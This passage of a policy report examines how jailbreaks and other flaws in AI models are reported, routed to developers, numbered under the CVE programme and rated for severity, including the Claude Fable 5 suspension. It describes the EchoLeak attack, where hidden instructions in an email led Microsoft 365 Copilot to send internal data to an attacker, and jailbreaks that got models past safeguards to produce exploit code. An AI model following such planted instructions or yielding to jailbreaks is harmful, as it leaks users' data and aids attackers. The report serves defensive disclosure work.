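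Longpre and colleagues counted eight systems that share reports, but not necessarily with competitors. A system qualified if its operator had a process for sharing with other parties, which could mean a government. They also examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty. The differences in the forms' length and content are a stronger finding, because they mean that a report written for one company has to be rewritten for the next.

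The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers or hosting companies, and four came from CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Security researchers tried early versions by filing real flaws they had already found. They warned that many reports of the same jailbreak with slightly different prompts could overwhelm the system, and suggested using software to recognise reports with similar meanings.

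Nobody from DeepSeek, Mistral AI or xAI took part, though these companies make three of the eight services in CERT/CC's April note. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge consulting mainly North American and European organisations. These omissions matter more for a routing system than for an ordinary survey, because developers that had no say in the report format have less reason to accept reports that use it.

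### From the FLARE-AI form to VINCE

A finder completes the FLARE-AI form in eight steps. In the first, the finder answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the normal process, and the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. A newly found jailbreak that has not caused harm would normally become a vulnerability report.

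The finder next gives contact details, which are optional, and names the affected systems. Later questions cover the flaw, the harm it could do, the evidence, and any plans to publish. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest route has about 30. In the last step, the finder downloads the report as a file that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send it to, based on the earlier answers, and the finder decides who receives it.

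This saves much retyping, but FLARE-AI does not check whether a jailbreak transfers. If the finder tests and names only two models, the developers of other vulnerable models may not be notified. Someone still has to look for them, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC could do so. The university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC and a separate AI Security Incident Response Team, has connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC, finders and vendors work on a case together. Staff from both teams review incoming reports and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with affected developers and with companies that build on their models.

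Delivery to developers is less advanced. The FLARE-AI paper describes sending one report to dozens of possible recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that the site was a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the site gives the finder a list of suggested recipients and a file to send by hand. None of the published accounts describes a jailbreak report going from the form through VINCE to several developers. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

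Changes to VINCE have since complicated the connection. CISA sponsored the original platform, and the Software Engineering Institute hosted it. On 17 September 2026 CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) reports that CISA is moving its active cases to the new platform. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders can keep using the old VINCE to reach CERT/CC, but reports to CISA must all go through VINCE-NT after 17 November.

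Carnegie Mellon describes a link from FLARE-AI only to the old platform. Unless someone also builds a link to CISA's VINCE-NT, a FLARE-AI report sent this way will reach CERT/CC's staff but will not open a case at CISA. This may matter little for jailbreaks, since SC Media quotes CISA as saying that VINCE-NT is for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID", and many jailbreaks may not qualify for one.

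### A new centre or an agreement between companies

FLARE-AI grew out of an earlier, more ambitious plan. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a large group of researchers including Longpre and Appel, urged developers to set up disclosure programmes that could handle flaws shared by many systems, and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, welcomed the idea and described how such a body could route reports to the right organisations and manage the timing of publication.

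FLARE-AI now does some of the routing, and CERT/CC can manage the timing when it accepts a case. A separate centre could still employ people who work only on AI models, and it could take reports about bias or dangerous advice that do not interest a software security team. But it would need money, secure systems and the trust of every large developer before it could do what CERT/CC already does. Expanding CERT/CC's AI work looks quicker, at least for jailbreaks.

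Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also called for a clearinghouse, a shared body that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them on. It would conflict with the confidentiality terms they criticise, so developers would first have to add an exception for it to their agreements.

Developers can also share findings among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing findings this way may be faster than going through an outside coordinator because the companies' safety teams can talk directly. It also keeps working prompts within a small group.

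In CERT/CC's April case, five of the eight affected services came from Forum members, so perfect sharing within the Forum would still have missed DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral. The finder also has no part in the exchange and cannot see whether it happened. The Forum's agreement is a useful addition to outside coordination, particularly for jailbreaks that a developer discovers in its own testing, but it cannot replace a coordinator that any finder can approach.

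### Whether the US clearinghouse takes model flaws

The newest body is Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026, after an executive order of 2 June told US agencies to create it. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists its tasks under the order as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, checking those found, and setting priorities for repairs and patches.

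Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in software. A model can now search code for security holes far faster than people can, and CISA expects more reports than its staff could sort by hand. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle screens these reports and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government had promised too much even for this purpose, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

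The published descriptions of the order and the clearinghouse neither invite nor expressly exclude reports of jailbreaks. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), quotes CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for traditional vulnerability disclosure. If an AI system found a prompt injection flaw that lets an attacker run code in a programming tool, the flaw could probably enter Gold Eagle as a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon has no obvious place there, because there is no code to scan or patch to distribute.

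CISA's earlier *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems, excluded AI safety topics such as risks to human life and health. The playbook belongs to a different programme and doesn't bind Gold Eagle, but it is further reason for a finder with a jailbreak to assume for now that the clearinghouse will not handle it. Carnegie Mellon University is more hopeful. It describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as positioned to be links in the clearinghouse's reporting chain, but it does not announce an agreement to accept model flaws.

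### Stolen reports

A coordinator that collected working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this risk and designed FLARE-AI to keep no central store of reports. The finder can create a report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, then choose who gets it.

This protects the website but not the recipients. A report sent to a dozen organisations can be stolen from any one of them. Even a government agency that advises others on disclosure can expose its own secrets and miss the warnings. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found access keys to CISA's own cloud systems in a public code repository. He sent nine notification emails without an answer, and CISA learned of the problem in May 2026 only when a journalist asked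 about it. The article does not link the keys to VINCE.

Without a coordinator, a finder sends the same prompt to each developer separately or posts it on social media, so most of the copies would exist anyway. A coordinator adds a particular risk because it holds many jailbreaks at once. It could reduce this risk by keeping the working prompt only while developers are reproducing the flaw, and a plain description after that. Longpre and colleagues already plan to give incident databases only public information while developers receive the full technical details. Deleting prompts would make later retesting harder, but that seems acceptable for the most dangerous subjects.

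### Developers that do not answer

CERT/CC cannot make a developer reply or fix a flaw. Its main source of pressure is publication, which is weaker for jailbreaks than for software because the developer's customers are usually not at risk. The six empty entries in the April note can be read pessimistically, though some of those companies may have acted without saying so on the record.

Better records would put some pressure on developers with little extra work. A coordinator could publish the date each developer acknowledged the report, whether the coordinator had reproduced the jailbreak on that developer's model, and whether the same prompts still worked on the day of publication. Readers could then distinguish a company that received a report and left the jailbreak working from one that fixed it without making a statement, which they can't do from CERT/CC's current table. Help Net Security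 reports that in July 2026 CISA and four allied cyber agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge reports within a stated time, ideally two or three business days. That would be a reasonable standard for AI developers too.

Records alone would not settle a disagreement like DeepSeek's. Only DeepSeek could compare the supposed system prompt with the real one, so outsiders could not check its claim that the model had invented the text. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed could examine such evidence confidentially.

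### Dependence on one government

CISA sponsors CERT/CC's published notes, and the machine-readable copy of the January note lists the issuing authority as "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA" (DHS is the US Department of Homeland Security). A finder in another country may not want an American agency to learn of a powerful jailbreak before their own government does, and a foreign developer may be equally wary of confirming a weakness. These worries are stronger for Gold Eagle because its members include the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects US networks.

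American developers might also hesitate to admit a serious jailbreak to a coordinator funded by the US government, for fear of being ordered to take their models offline. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the US administration had forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security concerns, then relaxed the order weeks later.

The April case is some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the only developer with a statement in the table, while the American companies have none. Its reply shows that a US-sponsored coordinator can get an answer from a Chinese developer, although one reply about a fairly minor jailbreak is little evidence of what DeepSeek would do with a dangerous one.

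Dependence on US money may be the more practical problem. CISA has already moved its own casework off the platform Carnegie Mellon hosts, and a later budget decision could leave CERT/CC with fewer people to handle AI reports. Coordinators in other countries could share the work if they agreed on who leads each case. FLARE-AI lets a finder skip American agencies and send a report straight to the developers, but then nobody is responsible for setting a common publication date.

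## CVE identifiers for jailbreaks and other model flaws

Sending one report to several developers is easier if everyone uses the same name for the flaw. Software companies use CVE identifiers for this. The CVE programme has no rule against giving one to a jailbreak, but its tests for what counts as a vulnerability, and for how many vulnerabilities someone has found, suit ordinary software much better.

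### How a flaw gets its number

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations authorised to assign CVE identifiers and publish the matching records. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has counted 510 of them in 42 countries. Many are companies that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. OpenAI is a CNA, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Organisations called Roots recruit and supervise groups of CNAs. The two top-level Roots are CISA and MITRE (Infosecurity Magazine, *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*, 2026).

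Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the company that makes the product, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and the company declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure.

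The programme's definition of a vulnerability covers damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability and, like CERT/CC's looser wording, violations of a security policy. A CNA may not refuse a CVE number solely because the flaw is in an AI system or a cloud service. If a record covers only hosted services, the CNA must tag it as such.

A CNA can reserve a CVE ID during an embargo, but it must cancel the ID if nobody ever publishes the flaw. The published record needs at least one affected product, the type of weakness and a link to a public account of the flaw. The record doesn't need a working attack, so a CNA could assign an ID to a jailbreak without publishing the prompt.

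The August revision also affects the NDAs in bounty programmes. A CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE identifier without accepting terms that prevent publication of the record. A developer that took requests only through a confidential bounty would lose its right to decide first whether to assign one.

### A library bug and a hidden instruction

CVE-2025-32375 was an ordinary software bug in BentoML, an open-source library for running AI models on a server. The server converted incoming data into program objects unsafely, which let an attacker run code. This kind of bug clearly merits a CVE identifier because the attacker gains control of a machine, the faulty code is in a known product, and users have to install a fix. The CVE record can also state exactly who is at risk. For example, a similar bug in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, affected all versions before 1.3.0.

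EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could obtain internal information by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and send the information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

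EchoLeak meets the first half of the CVE test because it exposed confidential information. The need for an identifier is less obvious, since only Microsoft could fix the flaw, but one reason is that customers may want to check whether they lost data before the repair. Microsoft had begun publishing "no action" CVEs for such flaws in its cloud services in June 2024, and Google later did the same, according to the CVE Program's board notes (2024).

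OpenAI might not assign a CVE identifier to a similar flaw in ChatGPT. Its numbering policy limits identifiers mainly to software that it distributes and generally does not reserve them for problems on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the current rule against refusing an identifier just because a product runs in the cloud, though OpenAI could answer that it also considers whether users need to act. If the flaw is public, a Root could overrule OpenAI's refusal.

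### A jailbreak of a bare model

Suppose a user queries a model directly, not through an email assistant or other product, and gets past its refusal training to obtain instructions for a weapon. This jailbreak fits the first half of the definition poorly because nothing has leaked or stopped working.

The jailbreak might fit the second half, depending on whether the developer's ban on weapons advice is a security policy. The developer may call it a safety or usage policy, and the CVE programme covers only technical cybersecurity flaws. But a finder could reply that the ban exists to protect people from attackers, and that the jailbreak gives an attacker access to help that the developer meant to withhold.

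Even if the finder wins that argument, under another rule CNAs should not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. The rule makes sense for antivirus software, which always misses some malicious files. Refusal training and classifiers that screen a model's answers are imperfect in much the same way, so the rule also counts against jailbreaks. It has exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation. If a coding error let some messages skip the classifier, the finder would have a good case. A universal jailbreak might show that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, but a developer could point to the other attacks that the safeguard still stops.

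The rules still leave some room to assign a CVE identifier, because "should not" means only that the programme advises against it. If a developer decides that a jailbreak of its own model is a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree. A CNA that cannot decide should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

OpenAI, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE numbering policy. A finder who keeps a jailbreak private therefore has to start a dispute, while one who publishes it can ask a Root to decide after OpenAI's standing refusal. This unfortunately encourages finders to publish, which gets a ruling faster but is more dangerous.

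The programme has discussed these questions for more than two years. At a workshop in March 2024, participants tried the proposed rules on examples of AI flaws and found no reason to deny CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). The workshop did not settle which model behaviours are vulnerabilities. In January 2025, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed" results from a survey in which the programme's AI working group asked its members that question. By October the group had drafted a playbook on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. It told the board that most problems arise in applications and not in the models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The August 2026 rules still have no clause on jailbreaks.

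NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases models, opposes assigning CVE identifiers to jailbreaks. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database. When an attacker extracts data through an insecure website, the fault lies in the website, because the database only answered the queries it received. On this view, a jailbroken model is also working as trained, and the application should have blocked the request.

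The comparison is weak for a model that its developer has trained to refuse, because refusing harmful requests is part of what the model is supposed to do, while nobody expects a database to judge whether a query is harmful. NVIDIA argues more convincingly that a flaw should get a CVE identifier only if that would help users identify and fix a problem in a particular model. A record that only repeated that language models can be jailbroken would not help them do that. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. That flaw belongs to a specific file that users can recognise and stop using.

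### Counting wordings and models

A finder who changes a few words in a jailbreak may have found a new flaw or the same one again. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide by asking whether the flaws are independently fixable, meaning that a company can repair one without repairing the other. They should assign separate CVE identifiers to independently fixable flaws, and a single identifier if they are unsure.

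The number of CVE identifiers needed for jailbreaks depends on how the developer fixes them. If the developer blocks a particular phrase, a reworded prompt may still work and need its own fix, whereas retraining a classifier on many examples may stop a hundred wordings at once. The finder has to request an identifier before anyone knows which fix the developer will choose. CNAs may also assign a new identifier to whatever an incomplete fix leaves open, so a developer that makes narrow fixes could accumulate many identifiers for what its engineers regard as one weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in leading models, which suggests how widely the count could vary.

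The opposite problem arises when one wording works on many models. A CNA must assign a single CVE identifier to products that share the vulnerable code, and should assign separate ones if they don't share it or if it is unsure. Competing developers don't normally share model weights, so the jailbreak that CERT/CC reported across eight services in a single note might have needed seven or eight identifiers. An evaluator who looked up one of them might never learn about the others.

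A single CVE number for language models' general inability to reliably resist hostile instructions would cover nearly every jailbreak of nearly every model, so the developer still couldn't tell which report an evaluator meant. Someone could argue for a single number because CNAs must assign just one when a product's functionality cannot be used securely at all.

### What a usable record would contain

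Models can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes a report harder for the developer to confirm. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten and each attempt is independent. If the developer tries it five times, there is a 59% chance that every attempt fails. The developer could then honestly say that it could not reproduce the flaw. It would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

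A record should therefore give the number of successes and attempts, and the date of testing, because a developer can change a hosted model, or the classifier in front of it, without changing the name that users see. By contrast, a record can list the affected versions of software that companies can install themselves, such as the software development platform GitLab. For a GitLab prompt injection flaw that could expose private discussions, the record reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427* gives exact ranges of affected versions, so an administrator can compare them with the version installed.

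For a jailbreak of a hosted model, a useful record might look like this invented example.

| Field | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's full model name, including any release date | A newer version may behave differently |
| Access route | Developer's programming interface, with no added system prompt | The public website may have other safeguards |
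| Safeguards active | Refusal training and the standard classifier | A success against a model without its classifier proves less |
| Success rate | 14 of 50 attempts, using one wording | Another tester can tell whether a different result is surprising |
| Test for success | Two reviewers agreed that the answer met a fixed standard | Testers may disagree about what counts as harmful help |
| Date tested | 3 to 5 September 2026 | The developer may since have changed the service |
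| Related findings | Same wording worked on two other developers' models | Readers can find the other affected developers |

Fourteen successes in 50 attempts is a rate of 28%, but because of sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. If a second evaluator measured 35%, that would not show that the model had become less safe.

Most of this could fit in a CVE record. CNAs can identify a product by dates as well as by versions, and they can mark its status as unknown until someone has investigated it. They must also state the type of weakness, normally using MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. According to the notes reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a jailbreak may have a different root cause and need a different entry. Since August, a CNA that cannot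 yet determine the type may leave it open.

The working prompt should stay out of the public record. A finder could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text, and later prove that they had the prompt on that date. Fingerprints wouldn't reveal duplicates, because changing one letter of a prompt produces a completely different fingerprint. Someone both finders trust would still have to compare the prompts or test whether one fix stops both.

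### AVID, ATLAS and other schemes

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already assigns identifiers to both software bugs and jailbreaks. It lists the BentoML and Langflow bugs as advisories, with their CVE numbers alongside its own. It lists jailbreaks as measurements, and a February 2026 entry covers a single jailbreak of several models. A shared entry suits transferable jailbreaks better than a separate CVE identifier for each developer. However, companies have not built their scanning and repair systems around AVID's identifiers, so a developer may never look them up.

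MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* lists it with AVID among the efforts to fill the gap left by CVE. Two evaluators can use ATLAS entries to see that they both used a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but not whether they found the same one. An ATLAS entry would therefore work well for classifying a flaw within a record but poorly as the record's identifier.

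*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposed a new database with standard formats for disclosing and cataloguing AI flaws, supported by an "AI bill of materials", a structured description of a model and what went into it. The bill of materials could help a company discover that its product contains a model with a reported flaw. Developers would have to be willing to publish accurate descriptions, though, and many closed models come with little public detail about their components.

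GCVE, a numbering scheme led by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, lets participating organisations issue numbers without asking a central body for each one. It gives existing CVE entries a parallel number, so the GitLab flaw is both CVE-2024-3303 and GCVE-0-2024-3303. A group of AI evaluators could in principle use such a scheme to number jailbreaks without waiting for the CVE programme to accept jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. But if several groups did so separately, one jailbreak could get several unrelated numbers.

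AVID looks like the best place to start recording jailbreaks, with a CVE identifier added whenever the flaw also qualifies for one. Evaluators would still have to agree on whether different wordings of a jailbreak count as separate flaws. The simplest rule would be to give each method one identifier, list the tested models under it, and split the entry later if a fix stops only some versions of the method.

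### What evaluators in different countries would gain

With a shared CVE identifier, an institute in Britain could ask one in Japan whether it had tested a particular jailbreak, without emailing the prompt. A developer could tell both institutes that it had fixed the jailbreak, and each could retest the model and add its result to the same record. Without a shared identifier, the institutes might report one jailbreak as two, or assume that a fix for a jailbreak found in one country also fixed a different one found in the other.

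The CVE programme could provide only part of this. An evaluator and a developer can share a reserved number during an embargo, but someone must eventually publish the flaw. A government that wanted to keep a biological jailbreak permanently secret would need another scheme. CNAs also should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. Institutes such as AISI often test models before release, and a flaw that the developer fixes before then might never qualify. Evaluators would need a private register for these cases that uses the same fields, with an entry made public only if the released model still has the flaw.

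### Europe's database and the CVE programme's future

ENISA opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025. The database gives flaws its own identifiers, but Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* explains that it is built around CVE identifiers. A jailbreak that doesn't qualify for a CVE identifier therefore doesn't automatically get an entry in the European database.

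ENISA may have more influence through its place in the CVE programme. It became a CNA in 2024 and later a Root, according to its *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management*. ENISA says it oversaw 20 CNAs by August 2026, and it hopes to become a top-level Root in 2026 or early 2027. If a European developer such as Mistral AI refused to assign a CVE identifier to a public jailbreak, a European Root might then decide whether the refusal was right. For a jailbreak of an American model, a Root in the United States would probably still decide.

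The programme also depends on US funding. CISA is its sole sponsor, and the contract for running it nearly expired in April 2025 before CISA extended it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA has since called the programme a top priority. That is reassuring for now, but CISA's priorities could change. Evaluators outside the United States would be wise to keep complete copies of their records under their own identifiers.

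A published CVE record may also lack details that users need. NIST, the US standards agency, traditionally added severity scores, weakness types and machine-readable product names through its National Vulnerability Database, a process called enrichment. NIST fell behind in early 2024, and the CVE programme began asking high-volume CNAs to supply more of this information themselves. In July 2026, participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) still complained of gaps in enrichment and in matching flaws to products. These gaps would be worse for a jailbreak, because a database employee could not work out the success rate or the safeguards in use from the model's name. The evaluator has to record them during testing.

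AI has increased the CVE programme's workload. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of CVEs rated high or critical in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The programme has planned a six-month pilot in which AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets requirements for evidence and human checking but doesn't cover jailbreaks of the companies' own models.

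This growth matters for disputed jailbreaks because they would often go to a CNA of last resort, which assigns numbers when no other CNA will. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that these CNAs already face growing queues and sometimes have to decide with incomplete technical information. A jailbreak that works only some of the time, on a hosted model that may since have changed, would be among the harder cases.

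## Rating how severe a jailbreak is

A shared identifier lets people discuss the same flaw, but a developer with a queue of jailbreak reports still has to decide which to deal with first. For software flaws, developers usually start with a CVSS score, which reflects how difficult an attack is and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, for example, defines one of the confidentiality measures by the effect on "the information managed by the system".

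A jailbreak that gets a model to write ransomware doesn't harm the model or its servers. If no system is damaged, the CVSS score is zero, however easy the attack is. An evaluator could count the damage to a future victim's computers instead, but would have to guess who the victim is and what the attacker manages to do. CVSS also leaves out what the attacker could have done without the flaw. That omission hardly matters for a bug in a motherboard, but if one model refuses a request, the person can try another model, a search engine or an ordinary hacking tool.

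Security teams have learned not to rely on CVSS alone even for software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. CISA has therefore stopped basing repair deadlines for US federal agencies on CVSS and adopted a decision method that includes such factors.

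### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A leading AI model went offline worldwide in June 2026 over a jailbreak whose severity was disputed by its developer and the US government. Many of the details come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which gives one side of the dispute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

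Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

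The public accounts do not establish whether Anthropic or the government heard about the jailbreak first. Anthropic says only that the order came after the government "became aware" of Amazon's report. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions a reported call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to the administration, but not whether Amazon had already told Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. That implies Anthropic knew something before the order, but CNAS also quotes Anthropic as saying it had only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

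If Anthropic is right, the government restricted the model before the developer had a reproducible written report. In an ordinary software disclosure, the developer would have had that report and several weeks to work on the flaw. The order came only three days after the model's release.

Anthropic later reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names as tested on the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the capabilities that make Mythos unusual. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rates.

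Two outside experts read the evidence similarly. Katie Moussouris wrote that she had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, and that they concerned prompts designed to support defensive security work, not mass exploitation. She thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions. Axios also reports that Anthropic brought in an expert who had helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty. Moussouris fits that description, and if she was the expert, her reading is not fully independent of Anthropic.

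### The government's case

CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It adds that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and that these jailbreaks apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. Axios reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped that Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would then return to general release.

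None of these statements gives a technical reason to think the jailbreak is worse than Anthropic says, but there is one. Showing that weaker models can reproduce what Amazon obtained does not rule out that the jailbreak could unlock more. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, so an official might reasonably fear that a jailbreak that looks minor would turn out to be serious. That fear could justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason for suspending the model before anyone had done that testing.

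Anthropic describes the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work that its classifiers block only out of caution. But in July it published a list of what the classifiers should stop, which includes developing exploits. Security teams write demonstration code to confirm that a flaw is real, and this code is often much less than a usable weapon. Still, the safeguard may have failed at something Anthropic meant it to prevent, even if the failure gave attackers nothing new.

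### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its statement.

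The government let a set of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The suspension lasted 19 days.

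A jailbreak alone cannot have been a good reason for the suspension. According to CNAS, Anthropic had disclosed in Fable 5's documentation that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Developers cannot wait for a model that nobody can jailbreak, so they and governments need a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

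### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic had begun drafting a measure of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners by the time the controls ended. It published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes, two for what it gives an attacker and two for how soon it could cause real harm.

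| Axis | Question | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools or weaker models can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many different tasks |
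| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter could still produce work that even a professional hacker would value. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few answers that work.

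The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the sort found in common tutorials, as an example of CJS-0.

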